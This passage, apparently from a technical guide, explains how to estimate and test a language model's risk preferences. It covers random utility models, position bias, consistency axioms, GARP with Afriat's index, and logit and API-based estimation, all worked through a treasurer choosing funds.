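Other studies of language models also have difficulty separating the strength of a preference from the precision of choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices by language models and 360 people, starts from a standard formula with one parameter for loss aversion, the extra weight on losses, and another for precision. If every prize in a gamble is a loss, doubling the weight on losses and halving precision leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The study's main analysis therefore replaces these parameters with separate measures of precision for gains and for losses, and uses the ratio between them as a rough guide to loss aversion.

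The choice of utility formula also affects identification. Buchanan and Foster cite Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, who showed in 2018 that under a common alternative to the formula for V, the utility gap between two gambles shrinks towards zero as risk aversion becomes very large. An extremely risk-averse chooser would then look almost indifferent, so a share near 50% could reflect either indifference or extreme risk aversion. The formula for V avoids this problem because the gap changes linearly with β.

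### Why the equivalence does not prove a stable preference

Any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of some scores, such as the logarithm of each probability multiplied by the temperature. Suppose a model answers "A" 70% of the time whatever funds the treasurer describes. At a temperature of 1, its logit for "A" is 0.85 higher than its logit for "B". The random utility formula fits these choices perfectly, but the "utility" depends only on the letter.

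The equivalence therefore holds for a model with a stable preference and for one without. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this by treating the usual requirements for a preference as restrictions to test, not as consequences of how a language model works. The logits within a single menu always form a ranking because they are numbers, so only comparisons across menus can show whether the same ranking applies to all of them.

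The formula is testable because κ and β are assumed to stay the same across menus. The treasurer used two menus to find two unknowns, so the formula had to fit those menus. The remaining menu tests the formula, which now predicts that the model will pick Fund B over Fund A 88% of the time. If she observes 55%, either the formula is wrong or the preference changes between menus.

Some models pass tests of this kind in other domains. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single utility ranking for each of seven models predicted choices that were not used to fit it. The choices concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, and average accuracy was 94%, which arbitrary scores could not achieve. But the paper also finds a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a ranking that predicts new pairs may still fail to predict what a model does in another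 kind of task.

### Preferences and mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the model tends to choose what it ranks higher. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this kind of assumption. They consider an observer who uses a person's behaviour to infer her reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for her. The observer must also infer her planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions and contains all her biases and errors.

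They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function. Applied to a model that favours Fund B, their argument allows at least four descriptions:

| Supposed preference | Supposed way of choosing |
|---|---|
| Return is good and risk is bad, with β at 0.005 | Picks the option it ranks higher |
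| Return is bad and risk is good | Picks the option it ranks lower |
| Every fund is equally good | Follows a fixed habit that happens to favour Fund B |
| Whatever it picks is good | Picks the option with the higher immediate reward |

All four descriptions predict the same choices in every menu. Reading the logits would not help tell them apart, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the behaviour completely. Acting on the wrong description could do great harm. Whatever the observer does, her loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

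Favouring simpler descriptions does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the habit and the "whatever it picks" description are among the simplest, because a short program can construct them from the behaviour alone. Reversing both the preference and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic account of someone's biases is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point informally and state it as a conjecture.

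They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions already.

The treasurer has already seen this problem in her own records, where neglect could look like extreme risk aversion. She mainly wants to predict what the model will choose, and the four descriptions are equally good for that. But if she wants to correct the model, it matters which description is true. Clearer figures might be enough to fix a mistake, while a default that differs from hers requires her to state the tradeoff.

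Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give an example of such assumptions in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had three language models play games in which a player's earnings could conflict with a partner's, with equality or with the environment. Their statistical model estimates the weight on each goal and five ways of departing from the best choice: imprecision, neglect of the future, planning only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and random lapses.

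A small contribution to a shared fund could reflect little concern for the partner or a failure to plan ahead. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning, but this approach can only find the kinds of error that the researchers included. They also had to make the absolute values of the weights on money, equality and the environment sum to one, because otherwise they could not separate the overall size of the weights from how consistently choices followed them.

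The treasurer's menus involve no planning, so the only remaining sources of error are imprecision and lapses. Menus with a heavily dominated fund help her separate the two, because imprecision would cause no errors in such an easy choice. Suppose the model ignores the funds in a share ε of cases and picks between them at random. As the gap in utility grows, the share of choices for the better fund then approaches 1 − ε/2 rather than 1. If the model still picks a heavily dominated fund 3% of the time, she can estimate that ε is about 6%.

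### What a correct assumption about errors makes possible

With the right assumption about errors, a principal can learn a great deal from a model's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's objective from its actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour.

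Suppose an agent chooses by softmax, so that it is more likely to take actions with a higher long-run value. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour can then differ in only two ways. One function may add a bonus for entering a situation and subtract it on leaving, adjusted for any discount on the future. It may also divide reward differently among an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither difference affects how the functions rank complete courses of action in that environment, so an observer can recover the whole ranking.

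If the agent always takes the best action, the observer can usually learn only which actions are best, not how the rest compare. The treasurer is in this position when the model's temperature is near zero.

An observer who assumes softmax choice can be wrong about the temperature and still infer the right ranking, but Skalse and Abate prove that any other error in the assumption can lead to a wrong ranking for at least some reward functions. Identifying only the best action requires a weaker assumption, that the agent takes the best action more often than any other. The treasurer can therefore be more confident about which of two funds the model favours than about a precise β, which depends on the softmax formula being right.

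A reward function that correctly predicts a model's choices may stop doing so when circumstances change. Suppose a fund has an even chance of a good or a bad year. One reward function gives 10 for a good year and 0 for a bad one, and another gives 4 for a good year and 6 for a bad one. Both average 5, so they imply the same choices. If the chance of a good year rises to 80%, the averages become 8 and 4.4. The fund is then better than an alternative worth 6 under the first function, but worse under the second.

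Choices at even odds cannot rule out the second reward function, even though it looks absurd. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity can be as bad as possible, even after a very small change in the environment. The remedy is to vary the odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine models using only gambles with even odds, and they acknowledge that such gambles may miss how models treat small probabilities. A treasurer who worries about rare but ruinous losses should include some in her menus.

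### Beliefs and the value of more money

A choice can also reflect what the chooser believes about the options. In Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues' *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), a principal delegates a decision to an expert who can investigate the facts before acting, though doing so takes effort. For example, a president might appoint a minister to choose between two climate policies. If the minister usually picks the same policy, he may believe the facts probably favour it, or he may simply like it.

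In the main model, the expert gains 1 from the right action and 0 from any other. Any set of choice probabilities can then be explained either by a suitable belief or by a suitable liking for certain actions, so the probabilities alone cannot identify both. With more general payoffs, a liking can produce some behaviour that no belief can. Varying the payoffs may therefore help to separate the two.

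The treasurer's menus state each fund's return, but the model may not believe the figures, so a choice that looks like dislike of risk may instead reflect doubt about the seller. Suppose the model picks Fund A over Fund B. If it accepts the stated returns, its β is above 0.0167. But a model with a β of 0.005 would also pick Fund A if it expected Fund B to return only 6% instead of the advertised 12%, because at that β it would choose Fund B only for a return of at least 6.6%.

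Abels and colleagues removed one such ambiguity from their games by telling each model the rule its partner would follow, so the model did not have to guess how the partner would act. The treasurer can likewise tell the model that auditors have confirmed the figures, or replace the funds with a lottery whose prizes and odds she specifies in full.

Mikaelson and colleagues point to another ambiguity. Someone who takes a small certain sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have little use for a large sum. The formula for V cannot separate these explanations. V is the average of x − βx², where x is the fund's actual return, and the aversion to risk comes from each extra point of return adding less utility than the last. When β is 0.02, extra return lowers utility once x passes 25%, so the treasurer should not use the formula for funds that could plausibly earn more than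 that.

The ambiguity is smaller when a model maximises the expected amount. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, come close to doing this, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is more risk averse. They argue that maximising the expected number of tokens in a game is especially strong evidence of risk neutrality when later tokens are worth no more than earlier ones.

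However, they also found that many of these models largely ignore what the payoff is and treat every scenario as a numerical problem. Such a model may just be picking the fund with the higher average payoff, when the treasurer wants to know which fund suits a reserve. Its choices would look risk neutral whether it was comparing averages or judging which fund suits a reserve.

### Explaining a cautious choice

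Suppose the model picks Fund A for the treasurer's reserve, as she would have done. This match doesn't tell her what the model will choose next, because that depends on why it picked Fund A. It may be cautious by default. It may have inferred from the word "reserve", or from other details about her company, that she wants caution. It may have treated the figure for Fund B as unreliable. Or it may have misread the numbers, for example by treating a standard deviation of 20% as a 20% loss in a typical year.

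She can separate some of these explanations by changing one part of the question at a time:

| Change to the question | Default | Guess about her wishes | Doubt about the figures | Misread numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company details that don't state a preference, such as its age | Same choice | May change | Same choice | Same choice |
| Who receives the money | Same choice | May change | Same choice | Same choice |
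| A statement that auditors have confirmed the figures | Same choice | Same choice | May change | Same choice |
| The same prospects written as dollar outcomes with their odds | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | May change |

Mikaelson and colleagues made several of these comparisons. They varied the wording and answer format, compared abstract bets with realistic stories, and presented payoffs as going to a human user, another language model or the model itself. A model that guesses what a user wants might choose differently when there is no user. But changing the recipient can also change how useful the money is, so a different choice would not prove that the model had been guessing.

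The table's predictions assume that nothing else about the question matters, but models can also react to changes of wording that should make no difference. The treasurer therefore needs a control, such as a sentence about the colour of the funds' logos, added in the same place as the sentence about the auditors. If the logo sentence shifts the choice as much as the auditor sentence does, she has learned nothing about doubt from the comparison. She should also repeat each version many times, because a change from 60% to 70% for Fund A can come from chance if she asks only ten times.

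If the model's choice does come from a guess about the treasurer's wishes, there may be no single β to estimate. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models for numerical judgments about what a person would prefer. Consistent judgments would imply, for example, that if a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, a payment of $20 would make her indifferent to exchanging the first for the second. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers to such questions. A model that infers the treasurer's attitude to risk anew for each menu could be similarly inconsistent, even if her actual attitude is stable.

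These comparisons cannot show whether a model favours caution itself or assumes that every principal is cautious and keeps that assumption throughout. Either kind of model would pick Fund A for any company and any recipient, with or without confirmed figures. If the treasurer writes nothing about risk, she can treat either tendency as the model's default. The two could lead to different choices if she writes that the company can afford to lose the whole reserve but doesn't specify how much risk to take, because a model that had only assumed she was cautious might then switch to Fund B.

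## Testing whether the choices are consistent

Before the treasurer estimates the model's β from its choices, she needs to check whether a single ranking of the funds could explain those choices.

Buchanan and Foster use six tests of consistency, each based on a condition that economists place on preferences. They ran the tests on twelve models that were available in June 2026 and that answer without reasoning first. Seven have published weights and five are commercial. The funds had returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models gave each answer as a single letter.

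### Answers off the menu and identical funds

In the standard theory described in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), an agent's preferences are complete if it can rank any two options or call them equally good. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures only the probability that the model answers with one of the letters on the menu. Ten of the twelve models scored above 0.96. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Some of that may be harmless, since models trained to format text can begin an answer with an asterisk.

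An unusable answer leaves the treasurer without a decision. If her software discards such answers, it may also distort her test, because the model might fail to answer more often when the choice is hard. But a high score is weak evidence of a preference, because a model that answered "A" to every question would score 1.

The reflexivity test, in which both letters describe the same fund, would catch that model. An unbiased model should choose each letter half the time. The score is 1 minus the difference between the proportions of "A" and "B" answers. A model that answers "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% scores 0.4, and a model that always gives the same letter scores 0.

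Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means giving the same letter at least 95% of the time. Six of the seven models with published weights favoured the first option, while Google's Gemma 4 favoured the second. This bias does the treasurer no harm when the funds are identical, but it could also affect the choice between funds that differ.

### Separating position from content

To measure that pull, Buchanan and Foster show the model each menu twice and swap the funds the second time. This is called mirroring. Suppose the treasurer lists Fund X first and Fund Y second, and the logit for the first slot is 1.9 higher than the logit for the other slot. She swaps the funds, and the first slot still leads, now by 0.9. If the first slot adds the same amount both times, while the advantage of Fund X changes sign, then

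position + content = 1.9

position − content = 0.9

The position effect is the average of the two gaps, 1.4. The content effect is half their difference, 0.5, and it favours Fund X.

The model favors whichever fund is listed first. At a temperature of 1, the model picks Fund X 87% of the time when that fund is listed first and 29% when it is listed second. Without the position effect, the model would pick Fund X about 62% of the time. A treasurer who used only one of the two lists would see a clear preference for the fund at the top of that list.

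Because each menu has its own mirror image, mirroring requires only that the position effect be the same in both orders of the same menu. The effect can differ between menus. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, it averaged +0.3 on one set of menus and about −1.0 on another.

Swapping the funds cannot distinguish a bias towards the first position from a bias towards the letter A, because the first fund is always labelled A. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference, so position is the more likely cause.

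Buchanan and Foster use mirroring to remove the position effect before they score the four remaining tests, but position still affects the model's choices. A treasurer who shows the model a menu only once gets an uncorrected choice, so the model may choose less consistently for her than its scores suggest.

### Dominated funds

The monotonicity test uses menus in which one fund has both a higher return and lower risk than the other. For example, Fund A (5% return, 10% standard deviation) dominates Fund C (4% return, 15% standard deviation). A model passes if it is more likely to choose the better fund. A failure would leave the treasurer worse off however she weighs return against risk, as long as she likes return and dislikes risk.

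All twelve models scored 1.000, so none of them misreads the figures so badly that it chooses the worse fund more often than the better one. They may still make frequent mistakes, because a model that chose the better fund only 51% of the time would also pass.

That gap can be large, as it is for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its estimated scale κ is only 0.039, so differences in utility barely move its logits. With its estimated β of 0.009, the formula for V predicts that it would choose Fund A over Fund C about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at a temperature near zero. The treasurer should therefore check both whether the model passes the test and how often it chooses a dominated fund at the temperature she plans to use.

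### Cycles and the money pump

The transitivity test uses three funds, shown two at a time. If the model prefers Fund P to Fund Q and Fund Q to Fund R, it should prefer Fund P to Fund R. Because each pair is a separate menu, the model can instead choose Fund R over Fund P, which makes the three choices a cycle.

Suppose the model prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, and the reserve is in Fund P. A broker offers to move the money to Fund R for a $200 fee, and the model accepts because it prefers R to P. The broker then offers a move to Fund Q and another back to Fund P, each for $200, and the model accepts both for the same kind of reason. The reserve is back where it started, and the company has lost $600. The broker can repeat this cycle, which economists call a money pump.

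The money pump works only if the model prefers each new fund by enough to cover the fee and nobody notices the pattern. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues showing that intransitive rankings in language models can be exploited this way.

A cycle can also hurt the treasurer even without a broker. If the model compares P with Q first, P wins and then loses to R. If it compares Q with R first, Q wins and then loses to P. The order of the comparisons decides where the money goes, and she could not tell this from a single recommendation.

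Scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models. Buchanan and Foster count only sets of three in which the first two choices form a chain, so a model choosing at random would score about 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score means about one chain in seven ended in a cycle.

Some of those cycles may come from chance. Buchanan and Foster asked this model each question 25 times. If a model tends to choose one fund 60% of the time, the other fund will still get a majority of 25 answers about 15% of the time. The treasurer should repeat the closest of the three comparisons many more times before concluding that a cycle is real.

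### Gradual changes

Buchanan and Foster test continuity by changing one fund in steps, from a version the model ranks below a reference fund to one it ranks above. The treasurer could hold the standard deviation of both funds at 20%, set the reference fund's return at 8%, and raise the other fund's return from 4% to 12%. At some return in that range, the model should be indifferent between the two funds. If it isn't, a tiny change in a figure can reverse a strong preference, and her estimate of the model's β will depend on which figures she used.

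All twelve models scored 1.000, but this test is lenient. A model passes if at least one step falls on each side of indifference. It could still pass if it switched from strongly preferring one fund to strongly preferring the other between two neighbouring steps, or even if it became less likely to choose a fund as the return rose.

### Adding a fund that nobody should choose

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third option is added. To test this, Buchanan and Foster add a fund worse than both of the others. The treasurer could likewise add a fund with a 3% return and a 25% standard deviation to the choice between Fund A and Fund B.

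Suppose the model chooses Fund A 60% of the time and Fund B 40% of the time when it sees only those two. After the principal adds the bad fund, the model chooses Fund A 30% of the time, Fund B 60% and the bad fund 10%. The odds of A against B fall from 1.5 to 0.5, a factor of three. The independence score is therefore 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. If the odds had not changed, the score would be 1.

A failure lets a seller influence the choice. The seller may be able to sell more of a fund without improving it, by placing a worse one beside it. The treasurer could cause the same shift by accident if she pastes in a longer list than she used in her tests.

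No model came close to a perfect score. The results for the four tests on which the models differed were:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
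| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

In Buchanan and Foster's results, the correlation between the reflexivity and independence scores is only about 0.24 across the twelve models. This gives little support to their claim that the two scores move together strongly, or to their suggestion that a single sensitivity to position causes both failures. For example, Gemma 2 treats identical funds fairly evenly but reacts strongly to a bad third fund, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does the opposite.

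### Why a low score can belong to a steadier model

The reflexivity and independence scores measure shifts in a model's odds, which depend on κ as well as on the size of the disturbance. Suppose that, for two models, listing an option first has the same effect as adding one point of utility, or roughly one point of return. A model with a κ of 0.1 would score 0.95 for reflexivity, while a model with a κ of 1.5 would score 0.36. The bias is equally large in both, but the more decisive model, with the higher κ, acts on it more often.

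The treasurer can correct for this by dividing the shift in log odds by κ. The conversion from average scores is rough, but it reverses the order of the two extreme models:

| Model | Independence score | Change in odds | κ | Equivalent change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15-fold | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2-fold | 0.039 | 4.2 |

Adding a bad third fund can reverse Gemma 4's ranking of two funds when their utilities differ by less than about 1.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is about 4.2. In terms of return, the model with the best score in the study is therefore easier to sway than the one with the worst.

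Decisiveness is only part of the explanation. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical versions of one model with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. The larger κ alone would have lowered the score only to about 0.8, so the most decisive version also reacted more strongly to the bad fund.

### When the order of the list decides

Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradicts the claim in their main text that position bias has no economic consequence. In the main text, they reason that models follow this bias only when the two funds are identical, so the money ends up in the same place either way.

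In the appendix, they take pairs of funds that differ, show each pair in both orders to the seven models with published weights, and count how often a model favours the same slot both times. In those cases position decides the choice, as in the example of Fund X and Fund Y. They did this for 1,260 pairs of each kind:

| Kind of menu | Average content effect, in logits | Share of choices decided by position |
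|---|---|---|
| One fund dominates the other | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Funds of equal utility to the model | 1.8 | 42% |

A fund's position in the list had no effect on the choice when one fund was plainly better, but it decided about one in seven tradeoffs, which are the choices the treasurer delegates. That share ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 8B. A model's reflexivity score, which comes from choices between identical funds, is a poor guide to how often position will matter. Gemma 4 had the lowest share despite a reflexivity score of 0.000, while Llama 3.1 8B had the best score and a share of 14%.

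The 42% for funds of equal utility can matter to the treasurer, because the funds are equal by the model's utility and may not be by hers. A model that is indifferent loses nothing by its own utility whichever fund it takes, but she might. Suppose Fund D has a return of 6.6% and a standard deviation of 20%. A model with a β of 0.005 is indifferent between Fund D and Fund A, so the order of the list may determine its choice. At the treasurer's β of 0.02, Fund A has a utility of 2.50 and Fund D −2.27, so she would lose nearly 4.8 units of utility if the model chose Fund D because it was listed first.

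If the model's choice depends on the order of the options, whoever writes the list has some control over the outcome. A platform that sorts funds by the commission it earns could steer the model without giving it any false information. The treasurer can check for this by running her real menus in both orders and counting how often the model picks the same position both times. Those choices are not evidence that the model prefers either fund.

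The appendix does not cover the five commercial models. All five scored below 0.1 for reflexivity, so a treasurer who uses one of them has good reason to run this count herself.

### Splitting a budget instead of picking a fund

A principal may want the model to divide money among several assets rather than pick one. Economists have a separate test for such choices, which grew out of Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. It uses budgets with different prices and requires no assumption about the form of the utility function.

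*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) contains a worked example that can be adapted to the treasurer's case. Asset G pays $1 in a good year, and Asset H pays $1 in a bad year. The model has $100 to spend for each choice.

| | Price of G | Price of H | What the model buys | Cost of its other basket at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 40 of G and 80 of H | $50 |
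| Budget 2 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 100 of G | $80 |

Under Budget 1, the model spent its whole $100 on the mixed basket when it could have bought 100 of G for $50. If it is maximising a utility function that rises with both assets, it must prefer the mixed basket to 100 of G. Under Budget 2, it spent $100 on 100 of G when it could have bought the mixed basket for $80. By the same reasoning, it must prefer 100 of G to the mixed basket, so no such utility function fits both choices.

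The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this kind of contradiction. If the model chose basket x when it could have afforded basket y, then x is revealed to be at least as good as y. If y is revealed to be at least as good as z in the same way, then x is also revealed to be at least as good as z, and so on along longer chains of choices. GARP requires that whenever x is revealed to be at least as good as y, directly or through a chain, the model never buys y when x would have cost less than the model's budget.

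Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two baskets is never less than the corresponding average of their utilities.) Andrews points out that, because of this equivalence, if the model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same choices can show that it failed to maximise a utility. But many different utility functions may explain those choices, so passing does not identify the model's preference.

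### How serious is a violation?

Researchers usually measure the size of a violation with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. They count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a share e of the budget, and lower e from 1 until the contradictions disappear. The index is the value of e at which this happens, so perfectly consistent choices have an index of 1. In the example, the mixed basket cost 80% of Budget 2, so the contradiction disappears once e falls below 0.8, and the index is 0.8.

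Many papers interpret an index of 0.8 to mean that the chooser wasted 20% of its income, but Echenique disputes this reading. The two baskets cost $200 in total. The model could have saved $20 by buying both at Budget 2's prices for $180, or $70 by buying each at the other budget's prices, for a total of $130. The amount wasted depends on the comparison, and the index does not measure either saving.

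*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index and its interpretation as a measure of cost efficiency. Under that interpretation, an index of 0.8 means there is some utility function for which the model could never have done better while spending 20% less. Echenique accepts this more careful wording.

His other objection matters more to a treasurer comparing models. He describes one consumer who follows the same preference in nine periods out of ten and another who switches every period between two opposed preferences. Both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst contradictions, not on how often contradictions occur. The treasurer can use the index to see whether a model's choices are nearly consistent, but she should also count the violations before calling one model more stable than another.

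Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first test of this kind on a language model. They gave GPT-3.5, now long out of date, 25 budgets to allocate in each of four areas, including risky assets, and repeated each set 100 times. The average consistency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for a group of Americans who did the same tasks. In the risk task, 95 of the 100 sets had no violations of GARP, whereas 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated it. When the model had to pick from eleven preset splits instead of allocating freely, the index for risk fell to 0.843.

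A model that always spent half its money on each asset out of simple habit would also satisfy GARP perfectly, because a standard utility function implies that behaviour. It would pass even if its choices took no account of what the assets were for. Chen and colleagues mention the "50-50 split" as a phrase that models may have picked up from their training text. In the main experiment, though, GPT-3.5 did not simply split its money evenly, since its estimated utility implies spending more on the cheaper asset.

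Andrews recommends harder versions of the test, with more than two goods and many more budgets, since a language model's answers are cheap to collect. He also recommends drawing the prices at random. When a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the budget, the index can equal 1 even though the choices violate GARP, and random prices make such ties almost impossible.

### A consistent model with the wrong preference

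A model's choices can be consistent whatever it wants to achieve. Andrews writes that the beliefs and utility of an agent that satisfies every axiom of expected utility "could both be terrible".

Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to give almost no weight to risk. It scored 0.948 for independence, higher than any of the twelve original models, and 1.000 for both monotonicity and transitivity. Its estimated β implies that it would favour a fund with an 18% return and a 55% standard deviation over one with a 17% return and a 10% standard deviation. If returns follow a bell curve, the first fund loses more than a tenth of its value in about three years out of ten, and the second does so about once in 290 years.

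This model would pass the treasurer's tests more easily than most, but it would be a disastrous choice for her reserve. She can find this out only by comparing its choices with the target she wrote for herself. An inconsistent model may match her target more often than a consistent one whose β is far from hers, though its misses will be harder to predict.

### Two readings of a pass

Buchanan and Foster conclude that, within limits, their models have a stable default attitude to risk. The models' ranking of funds mostly stays the same from menu to menu, but the strength of the preference depends on a fund's position on the menu and on whether other options are added. Buchanan and Foster therefore think the treasurer can measure the default and use it to predict choices, except between funds the model rates almost equally.

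Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, regards these tests as useful diagnostics of a trained system. But because the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of decision, he does not regard them as evidence that the system has a stable utility function in the sense of welfare economics, where utility measures how well off someone is.

Evidence from outside finance supports some of this caution. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on twelve sets of moral choices that differed in severity and presentation order. A single ranking could explain a model's choices in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. No model met this standard on all twelve sets, though GPT-5.2 came closest with ten.

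Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test than Buchanan and Foster's continuity test. For each of 100 statements, they wrote seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model that prefers one statement to another should still prefer it when that statement is improved, so the model should never choose a statement less often as it gets better.

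With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.6 met this standard in 76% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in only 41%. But when shown two versions of the same statement side by side, both models chose the better one about 99% of the time. They could recognise an improvement, but their choices did not consistently reflect it when they compared the statement with something else.

The standard is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the curves rose overall, and a statement's place in the order helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. These results fit a model with a real but uneven tendency better than one that answers at random. Consistency also varied by subject: without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 met the standard in 93% of comparisons about life and species but in 43% of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models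 reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, models may also be inconsistent in their attitudes to risk, because sensible people disagree about them.

The treasurer can run the same kind of test with funds. She raises Fund A's return in small steps, keeps everything else the same, and checks that the model never becomes less likely to choose it over Fund B. Fund returns are numbers with an obvious order, so she may well see fewer reversals than Ajayi and colleagues did with written statements.

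The two readings disagree more about how far the scores generalize than about the scores themselves. The treasurer needs the model's past choices to predict its next ones. She isn't trying to make the model better off, so she doesn't need to know whether it has a utility function in Rawat's sense. If the model passes, she has some reason to expect its past choices to predict new ones for funds like those she tested. She has much less reason to rely on the same ranking for a different model version, a new prompt or another kind of purchase, so she should record the version, the exact prompt and the range of funds next to every score.

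## Estimating the preference and its margin of error

Once a model has passed the consistency tests, the treasurer can estimate its β. In the earlier example, two shares of answers were enough to solve for β exactly, because the invented model followed the formula perfectly. A real model won't, so she needs the β that comes closest to matching its answers to hundreds of menus, and a margin of error around it. Buchanan and Foster use one method for models with published weights and another for models she can reach only through an API, which lets a provider's customers send prompts from their own software.

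### With published weights

The treasurer runs the model on each menu in both orders and reads the logits for "A" and "B". She needs only one run per list, because the logits don't depend on the random draw that picks the answer. Mirroring removes the position effect and leaves the part of the logit gap that comes from the funds themselves. Under the formula for V, this part depends on the riskier fund's extra return Δμ and its extra risk term ΔR:

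gap = κΔμ − κβΔR

Linear regression finds the two slopes that minimize the sum of the squared misses. The slope on Δμ estimates κ. The slope on ΔR estimates −κβ, so dividing it by the estimate of κ and reversing the sign gives an estimate of β. The gaps below are invented.

| Menu | Δμ | ΔR | Observed gap | Gap under the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 20) over (5, 10) | 7 | 419 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
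| (10, 40) over (6, 20) | 4 | 1,264 | −1.00 | −0.92 |
| (12, 35) over (6, 20) | 6 | 933 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Regression gives a slope of 0.403 on the extra return and −0.0020 on the extra risk term. The estimates are therefore 0.403 for κ and 0.0020 / 0.403, or about 0.005, for β. Buchanan and Foster did the same with 680 menus, each in both orders, which took 1,360 runs per model.

### With only an API

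A closed model returns answers instead of logits, so the treasurer asks each question repeatedly and counts. She then fits a binary logit, the standard statistical model for choices between two options:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR)))

Δμ and ΔR are now Option A's figures minus Option B's, and α is the average advantage of being listed first. β is −γ₂/γ₁. If the principal knows the temperature τ, she can calculate κ as τγ₁.

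Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of α, γ₁ and γ₂ that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose the model picks (12, 35) over (6, 20) in 13 of 20 answers. With a κ of 0.4, a temperature of 1 and no position effect, the formula predicts that the model will pick (12, 35) 63% of the time if β is 0.005 and 21% of the time if β is 0.010. The observed answers are more than 8,000 times as probable under the lower β. Software searches for the combination of values that best fits the answers to all the menus at once.

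Buchanan and Foster presented 400 menus in both orders and asked each question 20 times, for 16,000 answers per model. They left out answers that were neither "A" nor "B".

Sampling is a workable substitute for the hidden probabilities. In a test on an open model, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that estimates from one draw had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, rising to 0.85 with four draws and 0.92 with 16. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) found that a logistic regression built on sampled answers performed about as well as one built on the actual probabilities.

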